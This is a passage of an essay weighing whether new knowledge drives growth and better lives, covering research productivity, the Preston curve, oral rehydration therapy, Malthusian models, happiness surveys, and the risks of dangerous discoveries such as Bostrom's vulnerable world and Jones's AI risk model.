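Research productivity can fall even when each researcher adds as much knowledge as before. If the imaginary society that adds 5 units of knowledge a year to an initial 100 keeps the same number of researchers, its research productivity halves over twenty years, along with its growth rate. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In the American data, though, β is well above 1, its value in the imaginary society, so even adding a fixed number of units has become harder.

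Later work has mostly agreed that each further improvement takes more research. Clancy reaches this conclusion in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, which reviews the study alongside other evidence. A 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, disagrees about the cause. They matched patents to American firms over several decades and found that patents per researcher had risen, while the link between patents and a firm's growth had stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patents had declined. This does not refute the earlier study, because firms may have become more willing to patent small ideas, but it shows that the conclusion depends on how one counts ideas.

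### Inferring ideas from output

Nobody can observe A directly. Bloom and colleagues define the unit of ideas so that a constant flow of ideas produces a constant rate of growth. For the whole economy, they measure that flow by growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that measured labour and capital don't explain. If "ideas" means that unexplained part, the claim that ideas cause it is true by definition.

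The unexplained part also includes things other than ideas. Jones notes that total factor productivity fell for two decades in Italy and Spain. He attributes the fall to a worsening use of workers and capital, since neither country had lost its knowledge of how to make things.

Some of the case studies avoid part of the circularity by using physical measures, such as transistors per chip and bushels per acre, that don't depend on GDP. But these still measure the results of ideas, and one brilliant idea could raise them as much as fifty modest ones.

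A better approach is to measure firms' research spending directly rather than infer new ideas from output. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen did this, using changes in tax credits for research across American states and years. The credits made research cheaper for some firms than for others, for reasons that had little to do with how promising the firms' ideas were. Jones considers the study one of the more convincing of its kind, and reports its estimate that society earns a return of around 50 per cent on research.

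In 1993 Michael Kremer used a much older separation, when rising seas cut off five regions from one another: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more technology, and by 1500 they had. Eurasians had ocean-going ships and guns, people in the Americas had cities and farming, Australians lived by hunting and gathering, Tasmanians had simpler tools still, and the population of Flinders Island had died out. But there are only five regions, and the larger ones also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could domesticate. The tax-credit study is stronger evidence that research raises output, though it covers only a few decades in one country.

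### Useful knowledge and creative destruction

None of this explains why sustained growth began around 1800. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks it required a change in what he calls useful knowledge, which includes both knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of techniques. For most of history, people had techniques that worked without knowing why, so improvements soon petered out and people wasted effort on things that could never work. In Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, scholars and craftsmen began to exchange what they knew. Explanations of nature then led to better techniques, and new instruments and machines revealed gaps in the explanations.

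Mokyr's account resembles Deutsch's but draws on more history. It fits the steam engine well, since Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 relied on atmospheric pressure, which scientists had demonstrated in the previous century. Cotton is a weaker example because the spinning jenny needed hardly any science. Robert Allen has argued that people invented and adopted the jenny in England because wages there were high enough to make a labour-saving machine profitable, which they were not in France. Useful knowledge is probably a better explanation of why growth continued than of why it began in the cotton mills.

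In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of continuing growth within an economy, a firm that invents a better product takes the market from the firm that made the old one, then loses it when somebody improves on the product again. Suppose a new machine is 10 per cent better than the one it replaces. Users gain only the 10 per cent, but the inventor can take all of the old firm's profits, which can encourage too much research. But later inventors build on the machine without paying for it, which can lead to too little research. Established firms also have good reason to block newcomers. The basic model, like Romer's, assumes that ideas do not get harder to find, and the evidence on research productivity counts against that assumption.

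Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth requires. Aghion and Howitt shared the other half for their theory of creative destruction.

### Institutions and liberalism

Many economists think the deeper causes of high output per person are institutions, such as secure property, courts and limits on what rulers can take. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on how institutions affect prosperity. When Korea was divided in the 1940s, for example, both halves had much the same knowledge, but by most estimates South Korea now produces more than twenty times as much per person as North Korea.

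Korea is excellent evidence that institutions determine how well a country uses ideas, including ideas from abroad. It is weaker evidence about why there was so much for South Korea to adopt. Even with good courts, South Korea's investment would have run into the limit Solow described if nothing had been invented after 1800. Jones similarly argues that a country can gain a great deal by putting people and capital to better use, but can gain no more that way once it is using them as well as possible.

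The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argues in *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment* that the main cause of the rise in incomes since 1800 was the new liberal idea that ordinary people should be free to "have a go", rather than investment or institutions. She estimates that the average person lived on $2 or $3 a day in today's prices until 1800, and that the world average is now nearly 20 times higher. In her view, the cause of such a rise has to be both new and large enough to explain it. Rome had good property rights, China had long canals and Italy had science, yet none had a comparable rise in incomes.

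She also complains that economists have "firmly set aside" the creation of new ideas. This is unfair to Romer, Jones, Aghion and Howitt, who put ideas at the centre of their models. But Jones does write that more researchers produce more ideas just as more autoworkers produce more cars. Such a model cannot explain why a populous country might discover very little for centuries.

McCloskey's test for causes is too strict, though. Old conditions can have new effects when they combine or pass a threshold. If larger populations find more ideas, and those ideas help feed more people, growth can be too slow to notice for thousands of years and then speed up without any new cause. China also fits her account poorly. She credits its enrichment to liberal economic policies after 1978, but its people did not get the equal permission in politics and speech that she considers part of liberalism. Much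 of their gain also came from adopting techniques that others had already invented.

If liberalism was the cause of modern growth, Deutsch could still attribute that growth to knowledge, because he counts moral and political ideas as knowledge. But patents don't cover that kind of knowledge, and Jones's R doesn't include it. If knowledge means only new techniques, the evidence supports the claim that they were necessary for modern growth and can sustain it for longer than anything else on the list. It does not show that they mattered more than the institutions that let people find and use them.

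### Output as a proxy for ideas

Even this more modest conclusion is a problem for people who want to measure progress by knowledge instead of output. If useful ideas keep output per person rising, then output per person is evidence about useful ideas. In Jones's simple model, anyone who knows σ and the share of people making goods can calculate the stock of ideas, A, from output per person.

Estimating the growth of ideas from the growth of output can be badly wrong over a few decades. For the post-war United States, this method gives 2 per cent a year, twice Jones's own estimate, because education, employment and falling discrimination also raised output. For a single country, it can be wrong over a much longer period. South Korea, for example, grew largely by learning what others already knew. The method works best over a century or more and for countries that share ideas, once schooling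 and employment have levelled off.

Even then, output reflects only the ideas that people use to produce things they sell. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture added essentially nothing to GDP. A defender of Deutsch can fairly say that output omits much of what he means by knowledge. But anyone who values knowledge because it makes people better off cares mostly about the ideas that people use, and long-run output captures many of those. So they can't use the causal claim to show that output is a poor measure.

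## Whether new knowledge makes lives better

A medical idea can save millions of lives yet cost so little to use that it barely affects output, even in the long run. Such ideas are the best test of whether knowledge itself improves lives, because higher income can't explain their benefits.

### The Preston curve

In 1975 Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against national income per person for countries in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries and flattened out among rich ones. At a given national income per person, life expectancy was also higher in each period than in the one before.

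Life expectancy can therefore rise in two ways. A country can get richer and move along the curve, or the curve itself can shift upwards. To separate the two, Preston calculated what life expectancy countries would have had in the 1960s if the 1930s curve had still applied to their incomes. Any gain beyond that came from the shift. He concluded that income growth accounted for only 10 to 25 per cent of the rise in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s, and the shift for the rest.

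Preston (1980), in *Causes and Consequences of Mortality Declines in Less Developed Countries*, fitted a simple version of the curve relating life expectancy to income, using 52 populations. Life expectancy rose by about 7 years for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income, so doubling income added 7 × ln 2, or nearly 5 years. Life expectancy in Latin America was about 40 years in the late 1930s and about 60 in the late 1960s. If incomes there doubled in between, that would explain about 5 of the 20 extra years, and the upward shift of the curve would account for the other 15.

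Preston thought medical progress had shifted the curve, but the shift is whatever income does not explain, so, like total factor productivity, it may include other things. Schooling is the main rival explanation. Preston later took literacy and food supply into account as well as income, and *Wealthier is Healthier* (Pritchett and Summers, 1996) reports that he then credited rising living standards with about half of the gain in life expectancy in developing countries between 1940 and 1970. In *Education and Health* (2018), Wolfgang Lutz and Endale Kebede plotted life expectancy against average years of schooling instead of income, and most of the upward shift disappeared.

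Schools can only teach what somebody has found out, though. Preston and the economist Michael Haines found that in the United States in the 1890s, doctors' children died only about 6 per cent less often than the average child. By the mid-1920s the gap had grown to about 35 per cent. Doctors were well educated in both periods, so the most likely explanation is that they had learned how infections spread and how to prevent them at home by, for example, boiling milk and isolating the sick.

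### Salt, sugar and water

Cholera kills by draining salt and water from the body, sometimes within hours. Nineteenth-century doctors could already save patients by dripping salt water into a vein, but drinking it did not help because patients could not absorb the salt. *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae* describes the solution, which was to add glucose to the drink. The gut absorbs salt along with the glucose, and water follows. The medical journal The Lancet called the discovery of this mechanism "potentially the most important medical advance this century".

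Doctors first used oral rehydration therapy successfully in 1968. Three years later, cholera broke out in a camp at Bangaon, India, crowded with refugees from the war in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. *Dr. Dilip Mahalanabis (1934-2022)* recounts how Mahalanabis, the doctor in charge of treatment, did not have enough saline drips and let people with no medical training give patients oral rehydration solution instead. About 30 per cent of cholera patients in the camps had been dying, but fewer than 4 per cent of those his team treated died. He had no control group, but it is hard to think what else could have made so large a difference in a few weeks.

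Global figures collected in *Robert K. Crane* point the same way. In 1982 researchers estimated that there were over a billion cases of acute diarrhoea a year and nearly five million deaths among young children. Ten years later there were still about a billion cases, but deaths of children under five had fallen to three million. Cleaner water would have reduced the number of cases, so it can't explain much of the fall. Better nutrition and measles vaccines probably helped, because they make children more likely to survive an infection. In *The frog skin that saved fifty million lives*, Sachar and Hirschhorn (2019) estimate that the therapy has saved more than fifty million people. Both worked on the therapy, and any such total is rough, but even a fifth of it would be over ten million people.

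A packet of the salts costs a few pence, so the therapy adds almost nothing to GDP. At first it lowers output per person. If a village of 1,000 people produces $1,000,000 a year and the therapy saves ten infants, output per person falls from $1,000 to about $990.

In 2007 Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. From the 1940s, penicillin, the insecticide DDT and new vaccines reduced deaths most in the countries where the diseases they controlled had been most common. Life expectancy and population rose faster there than elsewhere, but output per person did not. Other economists dispute the result for output much more than the result for life expectancy.

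### How much income matters

Pritchett and Summers tested whether higher income itself makes people healthier. Income and health may also rise together because healthy people earn more, or because good government produces both. They compared five-year changes in income and health within 58 developing countries between 1960 and 1985, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same in a country, such as its climate. They then looked only at the part of income growth associated with four factors that were unlikely to affect infants directly, such as changes in the world prices of a country's exports. These estimates were imprecise, and one of the four factors failed a statistical test, but all of them showed an effect at least as large as the first comparison did.

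Pritchett and Summers concluded that in the long run, a 1 per cent rise in income reduces infant and child mortality by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. They attributed more than half a million child deaths in 1990 to the slow growth of developing countries in the 1980s.

They also found that differences in income growth explained about 40 per cent of the differences between countries in how far mortality fell. This figure is not comparable with Preston's lower estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, which is income's share of the overall improvement. A new vaccine that reduces deaths equally everywhere, for example, may explain most of the fall in mortality but none of the differences between countries.

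Between 1960 and 1990, income per person in their sample grew by 71 per cent on average, and infant mortality fell by 50 per cent. The middle of their range of estimates implies that this income growth would have reduced infant mortality by about 15 per cent. Their estimates also imply that infant mortality fell by about 5 per cent every five years, or 26 per cent over thirty years, for reasons unconnected with income or schooling. They think much of the improvement that income does not explain came from the spread of low-cost treatments and preventive measures. So although they wrote in defence of economic growth, their figures fit Preston's quite well. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006), who stress how closely health follows income outside rich countries, also tentatively concluded that scientific and technical advances are the ultimate source of better health.

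### Getting knowledge to the people who need it

Even a very cheap treatment does nothing until it reaches patients. *Using Oral Rehydration Therapy (ORT) in the Community* stresses that mothers and local practitioners need to know about the therapy, because it has to be used where children fall ill, which is mostly at home. Half a century after Bangaon, fewer than half of the children with diarrhoea in poor countries received the salts. Bollyky (2022), in *Oral Rehydration Salts, Cholera, and the Unfinished Urban Health Agenda*, points to the diarrhoeal disease that remains in the fast-growing cities of poor countries. Those cities need sewers and piped water, which engineers have known how to build since the nineteenth century but which cost far more than a packet of salts.

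Schooling helps too. In Pritchett and Summers's data, infant mortality fell about 2 percentage points faster every five years for each extra year of average schooling. Policy also makes a large difference. Between 1960 and 1990, income per person rose by only 51 per cent in Sri Lanka and 39 per cent in Jamaica, yet infant mortality fell by more than 70 per cent in both. Pakistan's income nearly doubled over the same period, but its infant mortality fell by only 36 per cent.

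*Global Disparities in Premature Mortality* (Karlsson, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each region lags behind the best that any sizeable country has achieved. In the healthiest country, the chance of dying before the age of 70 was 57 per cent at the death rates of 1900 and 12 per cent at those of 2019. In sub-Saharan Africa it was still 52 per cent in 2019, a level the healthiest country last recorded in 1916. Most of the knowledge behind the lower figure is in textbooks that African doctors have read, so the gap has more to do with money, institutions and local conditions than with undiscovered science.

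The United States shows that money alone is not enough. Its chance of early death in 2019 was 22 per cent, which is what the 1976 curve would give for a country with its income. Knowledge also doesn't help everyone in a rich country equally. According to *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*, the Swedish curve has shifted most for people with high incomes, especially men. These people may get new treatments sooner, or they may be quicker to give up smoking and other habits found to be dangerous.

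### More people on the same income

All of this evidence comes from the past century and a half. Before that, better techniques seem mostly to have increased the population rather than made people richer. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this idea, which goes back to Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay on population.

In their model, a worker's income is

y = (AX/L)^α

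where A is the level of technology, X the amount of land, L the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1. More workers on the same land each produce less. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ, so each adult has γy/ρ surviving children. The population stops changing when that number is 1, which happens when

y = ρ/γ

Technology does not appear in this equation, so an invention has no effect on income in the long run.

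Suppose α is a half, income starts at 1, and an invention makes A four times as large.

| Generation | Workers | Income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 100 | 1.00 |
| First | 100 | 2.00 |
| Second | 200 | 1.41 |
| Third | 283 | 1.19 |
| Fourth | 336 | 1.09 |
| Eventually | 400 | 1.00 |

An improvement in technology raises income for the first few generations, until population growth brings it back to its old level. Income can stay above that level only if technology keeps improving, and even then the gain is small. If technology improves by 1 per cent every generation, income settles just 1 per cent higher than it would with no improvement.

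To test the model, Ashraf and Galor estimated how advanced each country was in 1500 from the number of years since its people had taken up farming, because early farmers had a head start in developing writing, metalwork and transport. Across the 31 countries with income estimates, a 1 per cent longer history of farming went with a population 1.34 per cent denser but income per person only 0.16 per cent higher, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

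The result for density is solid. It holds across 147 countries, and also when the analysis uses only the differences in farming history that came from which wild plants and animals happened to live in each region. The result for income is weaker, because historians' estimates of income in 1500 involve a lot of guesswork. The income data also cover so few countries that the true effect could be as high as about 0.4 per cent, still only a third of the effect on density.

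If a population grows and its standard of living stays the same, whether that is progress depends on whether extra lives count. On what philosophers call the total view, a population of 400 people whose lives are worth living is better than one of 100 whose lives are equally good. On the average view, the two are equally good. Both views have consequences that most people dislike. Derek Parfit pointed out that the total view implies that some vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The average view implies that adding a happy person is bad if everyone else is slightly happier.

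The causal claim that knowledge makes people better off does not depend on settling this, because it concerns how well people's lives go, not how many people there are. People in 1500 knew far more than people in the year 1, but on these estimates their incomes were hardly higher. Someone who takes the total view can still call those centuries progress, and so can Deutsch, who would add that more people can create more knowledge. But the causal claim is at best weakly supported for that period. The case of the children who survived cholera at Bangaon is different because they had already been born, and survival benefited each of them.

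After about 1800, technology began to improve much faster than population could grow. Later, people started to have fewer children as they got richer, which broke the model's link between income and population.

### Who receives the gains

Since then, competition has spread the gains from new ideas widely. In 2004 William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business captured 2.2 per cent of the total gain from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. By his estimate, innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first, but their share shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as rivals catch up, so after ten years it is below 1 per cent. Most of the rest goes to consumers through lower prices.

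This is good evidence that new techniques do much more than enrich inventors. However, Nordhaus used productivity growth to infer the total gain, so his estimate depends on output, unlike the evidence on mortality. He also measured gains in money, and people who buy more gain more. A weaver replaced by a machine may be much worse off even with cheaper cloth.

### Reported happiness

People can live longer and have more without enjoying life more. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier since 1946, although their incomes had risen a lot. The pattern continued between 1972 and 2018, when real output per person roughly doubled while the share of Americans who called themselves very happy stayed at about a third. Easterlin argued that people judge their income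 by comparing it with other people's, so nobody feels better off when everyone gets richer.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008. Using data from many more countries, they found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives and that satisfaction usually rises as a country's economy grows, though they regarded the United States as an exception. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied that such results mix up long-run growth with recoveries from slumps. In eastern Europe, for example, output and satisfaction both collapsed around 1990 and then recovered together. Over longer periods, they found no significant connection between a country's growth rate and its trend in happiness. Their most striking case is China, where people were no more satisfied in 2010 than in 1990 although they consumed about four times as much.

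More recent debate concerns what the answers mean. Someone who rates life at 7 out of 10 today may have a higher standard for a 10 than someone who gave the same answer in 1955. In 2025 Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik tried to correct for this with old American surveys that asked people to rate both their current lives and their lives some years earlier. In the corrected ratings, Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. This result makes Easterlin's conclusion less secure but doesn't refute it, because the method relies on memory and people may like to believe that their lives have improved.

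Americans' reported happiness stayed flat for decades while both output and knowledge grew, so if it is evidence against output as a source of happiness, it is equally evidence against knowledge. Comparisons between countries favour output. Income explains a good deal of why Danes are more satisfied than Indians, but the world's stock of knowledge can't explain the difference, because people in both countries can read the same medical journals. Deutsch could say that people who solve their problems move on to better ones and so may never report feeling satisfied, but then surveys couldn't support his view either.

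Surveys of life satisfaction miss one large benefit of knowledge, longer life, because they only reach people who are alive. If everyone rates life at 7 out of 10 and life expectancy rises from 50 to 70, the average answer is still 7, but people have, on average, twenty more years that they consider good.

### Where the causal claim holds

The evidence that new knowledge makes lives better is strongest for survival since the late nineteenth century. New knowledge about disease is probably the main reason people in nearly every country now live longer than equally poor people did in 1900. It benefited poor people as well as rich ones, but only where somebody paid to deliver it and people had learned how to use it. There is little sign that knowledge produced lasting gains in the average person's standard of living before 1800. The evidence on happiness since 1950 is too disputed to support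 the claim that new knowledge has increased it. Today's differences in health between countries depend more on income, schooling and government than on discoveries, because most of the relevant discoveries are available to every country.

This narrower claim still covers large differences in life expectancy, as Pritchett and Summers's averages for groups of countries show. In 1960, the second-poorest quarter of countries had an average income of $1,069 per person and a life expectancy of 43. In 1990, the poorest quarter had an average income of $660, in the same prices, but a life expectancy of 50. Measured by output, people in the first group were much better off, even though their life expectancy was seven years lower.

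## Knowledge that does harm

Knowledge that protects people from a disease can also help somebody spread it. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980. According to Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme, its scientists grew the virus by the tonne in the 1980s for use in missiles. They relied on virology that others had developed largely to prevent disease.

Cases like this are the basis of an old objection to equating progress with the growth of knowledge:

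1. New knowledge gives people more power, including power to harm each other.
2. Nothing about the growth of knowledge guarantees that people will use this power well.
3. So knowledge can grow while lives get worse.
4. A change that makes lives worse is not progress.
5. So progress does not consist in the growth of knowledge.

Someone who accepts the constitutive claim would reject premise 4. Deutsch mostly disputes premise 2, because he thinks knowing how to use power well is also knowledge. The objection defeats the causal claim only if the harms outweigh the gains. Life expectancy rose greatly over a century that included two world wars, so the harms have not outweighed the gains so far.

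### Rousseau and Gray

In 1750 Jean-Jacques Rousseau won a prize from the Academy of Dijon for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had helped to purify morals. He argued that it had corrupted them. In this essay, his first *Discourse*, he wrote that morals depend on the progress of learning as regularly as the tides depend on the moon. He claimed that Egypt, Greece, Rome and China had all become learned and then fallen to conquerors, whereas the Spartans had been ignorant and brave. He thought that learning goes with idleness and luxury, and that it teaches people to admire talent more than virtue, so that they ask whether a book is well written rather than whether it is useful.

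Rousseau's history is poor evidence because he hand-picked his examples, and a people can be conquered without being corrupt. Sparta also lived off the forced labour of the helots, a population it had conquered. His point about talent is more plausible, but he did not think people could recover their virtue by forgetting what they knew. He told critics of the *Discourse* that burning the libraries would return Europe to barbarism without improving anyone's morals.

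The philosopher John Gray argues that ethical progress is not cumulative in the way science is, so each generation has more power than the last without being more likely to use it well. He does not claim that learning corrupts people. In *Straw Dogs* (2002), he accepts that the growth of knowledge is practically irreversible and that government and society sometimes improve, but he thinks social and political improvements are always temporary. One of his examples is torture, which European governments abolished in law during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. American officials nevertheless authorised waterboarding after the attacks of September 2001.

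### Bostrom's urn

A third version of the objection would hold even if nearly everyone were decent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they cannot un-invent a technology once they have drawn it.

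Suppose one invention in ten thousand is a black ball. The chance of drawing a thousand balls without a black one is about 90 per cent, so a thousand safe inventions would be little evidence that the urn contained no black balls. The chance of drawing ten thousand without one is only about 37 per cent.

Bostrom's main example concerns the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing on the subject, but few would have listened unless he told them why, which would have spread the secret. Eventually any good science student could have worked it out, and a few people could have destroyed many cities.

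The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first left what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everybody opposes, countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade.

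Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He notes that European ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These peoples suffered a catastrophe at a time when humanity's knowledge was growing quickly.

The hypothesis does not contradict Deutsch's principle of optimism. A period of vulnerability ends if somebody finds an affordable defence, so anyone who died before then would have died because, as Deutsch puts it, people did not know enough in time. Bostrom and Deutsch disagree more about what to do. Bostrom thinks a general defence would require far more policing and global governance, perhaps including real-time surveillance of everyone. A government with that power could silence its critics, which Deutsch considers about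 the worst thing a government can do. Such a government might itself be a black ball by Bostrom's definition, since he counts ideologies and institutional designs as inventions too.

### How much risk growth is worth

If discovery is dangerous as well as useful, the best rate of discovery may be lower than the fastest possible one. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, extended the theory of economic growth to include technologies that save or threaten lives. As people get richer, they usually care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive to enjoy what they have. Under standard assumptions, the best rate of consumption growth can therefore be well below what is feasible.

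Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied the same idea to a technology that could make everyone rich or kill everyone. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life is worth around $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year each, so *v* is about 6. Suppose that using AI for another year raises consumption permanently by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. The gain is 10 per cent of consumption and the expected loss is *v* per cent of consumption, so people should keep using AI until *v* reaches 10.

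How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. The table sets today's consumption, *c*, to 1 and compares two common assumptions.

| | Value falls slowly | Value falls quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a year of life | 6 + ln *c* | 7 − 1/*c* |
| *v* | 6 + ln *c* | 7*c* − 1 |
| Consumption when *v* = 10 | 54.6 | 1.57 |
| Years of AI-driven growth | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% |

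In the left-hand column, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the right-hand column, they should stop after four and a half years, because even infinite consumption could only raise the benefit of a year of life from 6 to 7. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, they should not start under either assumption, because the point to stop would be when *v* reached 5, and it is already 6.

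Jones says the yearly risks are "completely made up", so the calculation can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is. But it shows that two people could agree about the danger and the growth rate and still disagree about whether the fifth year of discovery was worth having.

The acceptable risk also depends on the kind of discovery. In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the technology. Under the right-hand assumption, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent to raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and up to 7.1 per cent for infinite consumption. If the technology also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, they should accept up to 29 per cent for the faster growth. The limit is higher because longer life doesn't lose its value as quickly as extra consumption does.

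This last result relies on treating a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. They might think, for instance, that extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations from existing.

### Leaving a dangerous period sooner

Slower discovery is not always safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that people who stop developing technology remain exposed to the dangerous technology they already have. Suppose the world faces a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of destroying itself until it learns how to make its weapons safe. The chance of surviving is 82 per cent if that takes 200 years, and 90 per cent if research goes twice as fast and it takes 100. If research stops, the yearly risk continues and the world will eventually destroy itself.

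Growth can also make people willing to pay more for safety, for the reason Jones gives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that risk may therefore rise at first, while people are poor enough to accept it, and then fall as they get richer. In their simulation, the yearly risk today is 0.1 per cent and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ahead ten years in technological development would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

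The argument is stronger for risks that come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, than for risks that come from discovering one. If the urn contains a black ball, drawing faster brings the disaster forward, and only stopping can prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if all the risk comes from new discoveries, complete stagnation is the safest course. Their main results also assume that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together and that governments respond sensibly to risk. They cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that actual policy falls far short of this.

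In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that because some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against halting all research, but it does not help much in deciding whether to pursue a particular line of research that could itself be dangerous.

### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

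On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) jointly announced a discovery of this kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be impossible to solve quickly. The companies said the weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed", but are not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings had rattled markets in the week leading up to the announcement.

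If progress is the growth of knowledge, the researchers made progress when they found the weaknesses, because they learned that some problems are easier than experts had believed. Whether the discovery also made people safer depends on who else would have found the weaknesses, and when. If criminals or a hostile government would have found them in 2028, an early warning could prevent a lot of harm. If nobody else would have found them for decades, the discovery created a danger, because the methods could leak. The companies argue that other laboratories will make similar discoveries anyway. They have an interest in saying so, but their claim is more believable because two companies found weaknesses separately.

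In December the companies told the public that weaknesses exist, but not what they are, and urged everyone to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. This was a compromise on a problem like Szilard's, since a warning has to persuade people to act without telling attackers how to attack. Even so, attackers now know there is something to look for, and most cryptographers can't check the findings. Anthropic had openly published an earlier attack, on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because it affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anybody could check that attack by running the code.

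People will be safer once they have replaced the vulnerable systems. Both companies plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, rather than several years later. The work will need little new knowledge, because the replacement standards were already available. Some of the harm may be impossible to undo. If the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who has been storing other people's encrypted messages may eventually be able to read them, even if the owners of those messages replace their systems now.

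The timing of these discoveries was fortunate. Green wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was already moving to new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). The US government published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. If researchers had found the same weaknesses in 2010, they would have added just as much to human knowledge, but nobody would have had a tested replacement ready.

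### Deutsch's reply

Deutsch thinks we have more to fear from too little knowledge than from new knowledge. He claims that a little more knowledge would have saved nearly all the civilisations that perished, and says in an extract in Sivers that very few, if any, "could have been saved by greater caution about innovation". He also uses the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid whatever might be disastrous, to argue against its supporters. Nobody can be sure that what we know today is enough to deal with the next plague or asteroid, so refusing to learn more might be disastrous too.

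Bostrom also knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions. But the historical record is weak evidence about extinction, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to discuss it. Before 1945 no weapon could have come close to killing everyone. Deutsch in particular should not rely on the record, since he rejects the idea that repeated experience shows what will happen next. His better argument is that people face some dangers whatever they do, and can only deal with them by learning how.

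That argument is convincing for asteroids and natural plagues, which would threaten people even if research stopped, but less so for dangers that exist only because of a discovery. Deutsch complained to Horgan that there was no plan to defend people from weapons of mass destruction. As he says, such a plan would need new knowledge, but people also needed new knowledge to build the weapons.

Deutsch faces a harder problem, because he expects people to make mistakes and then correct them, and some mistakes would leave nobody to correct them. He could reply that people can often find a mistake by criticising an idea before they try it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, for example, physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. But in 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about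 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Physicists learned from the error in the second calculation. If the first had been wrong instead, they would have had no chance to learn. Deutsch's theory gives him a reason to treat such cases differently, because he says that people must never destroy their means of correcting errors, and extinction would destroy all of them. He can support extra caution about a few discoveries without giving up his general view. But he would then be judging those discoveries partly by their consequences, not only by how much they explain.

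### Whether moral knowledge grows

Deutsch's other reply is that people also learn how to live together, and that their values can keep improving. The abolition of slavery is the best example. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. Abolitionists won partly through the kind of criticism Deutsch admires, such as pointing out that many American slaveholders said the people they enslaved were incapable of learning while supporting laws against teaching them to read.

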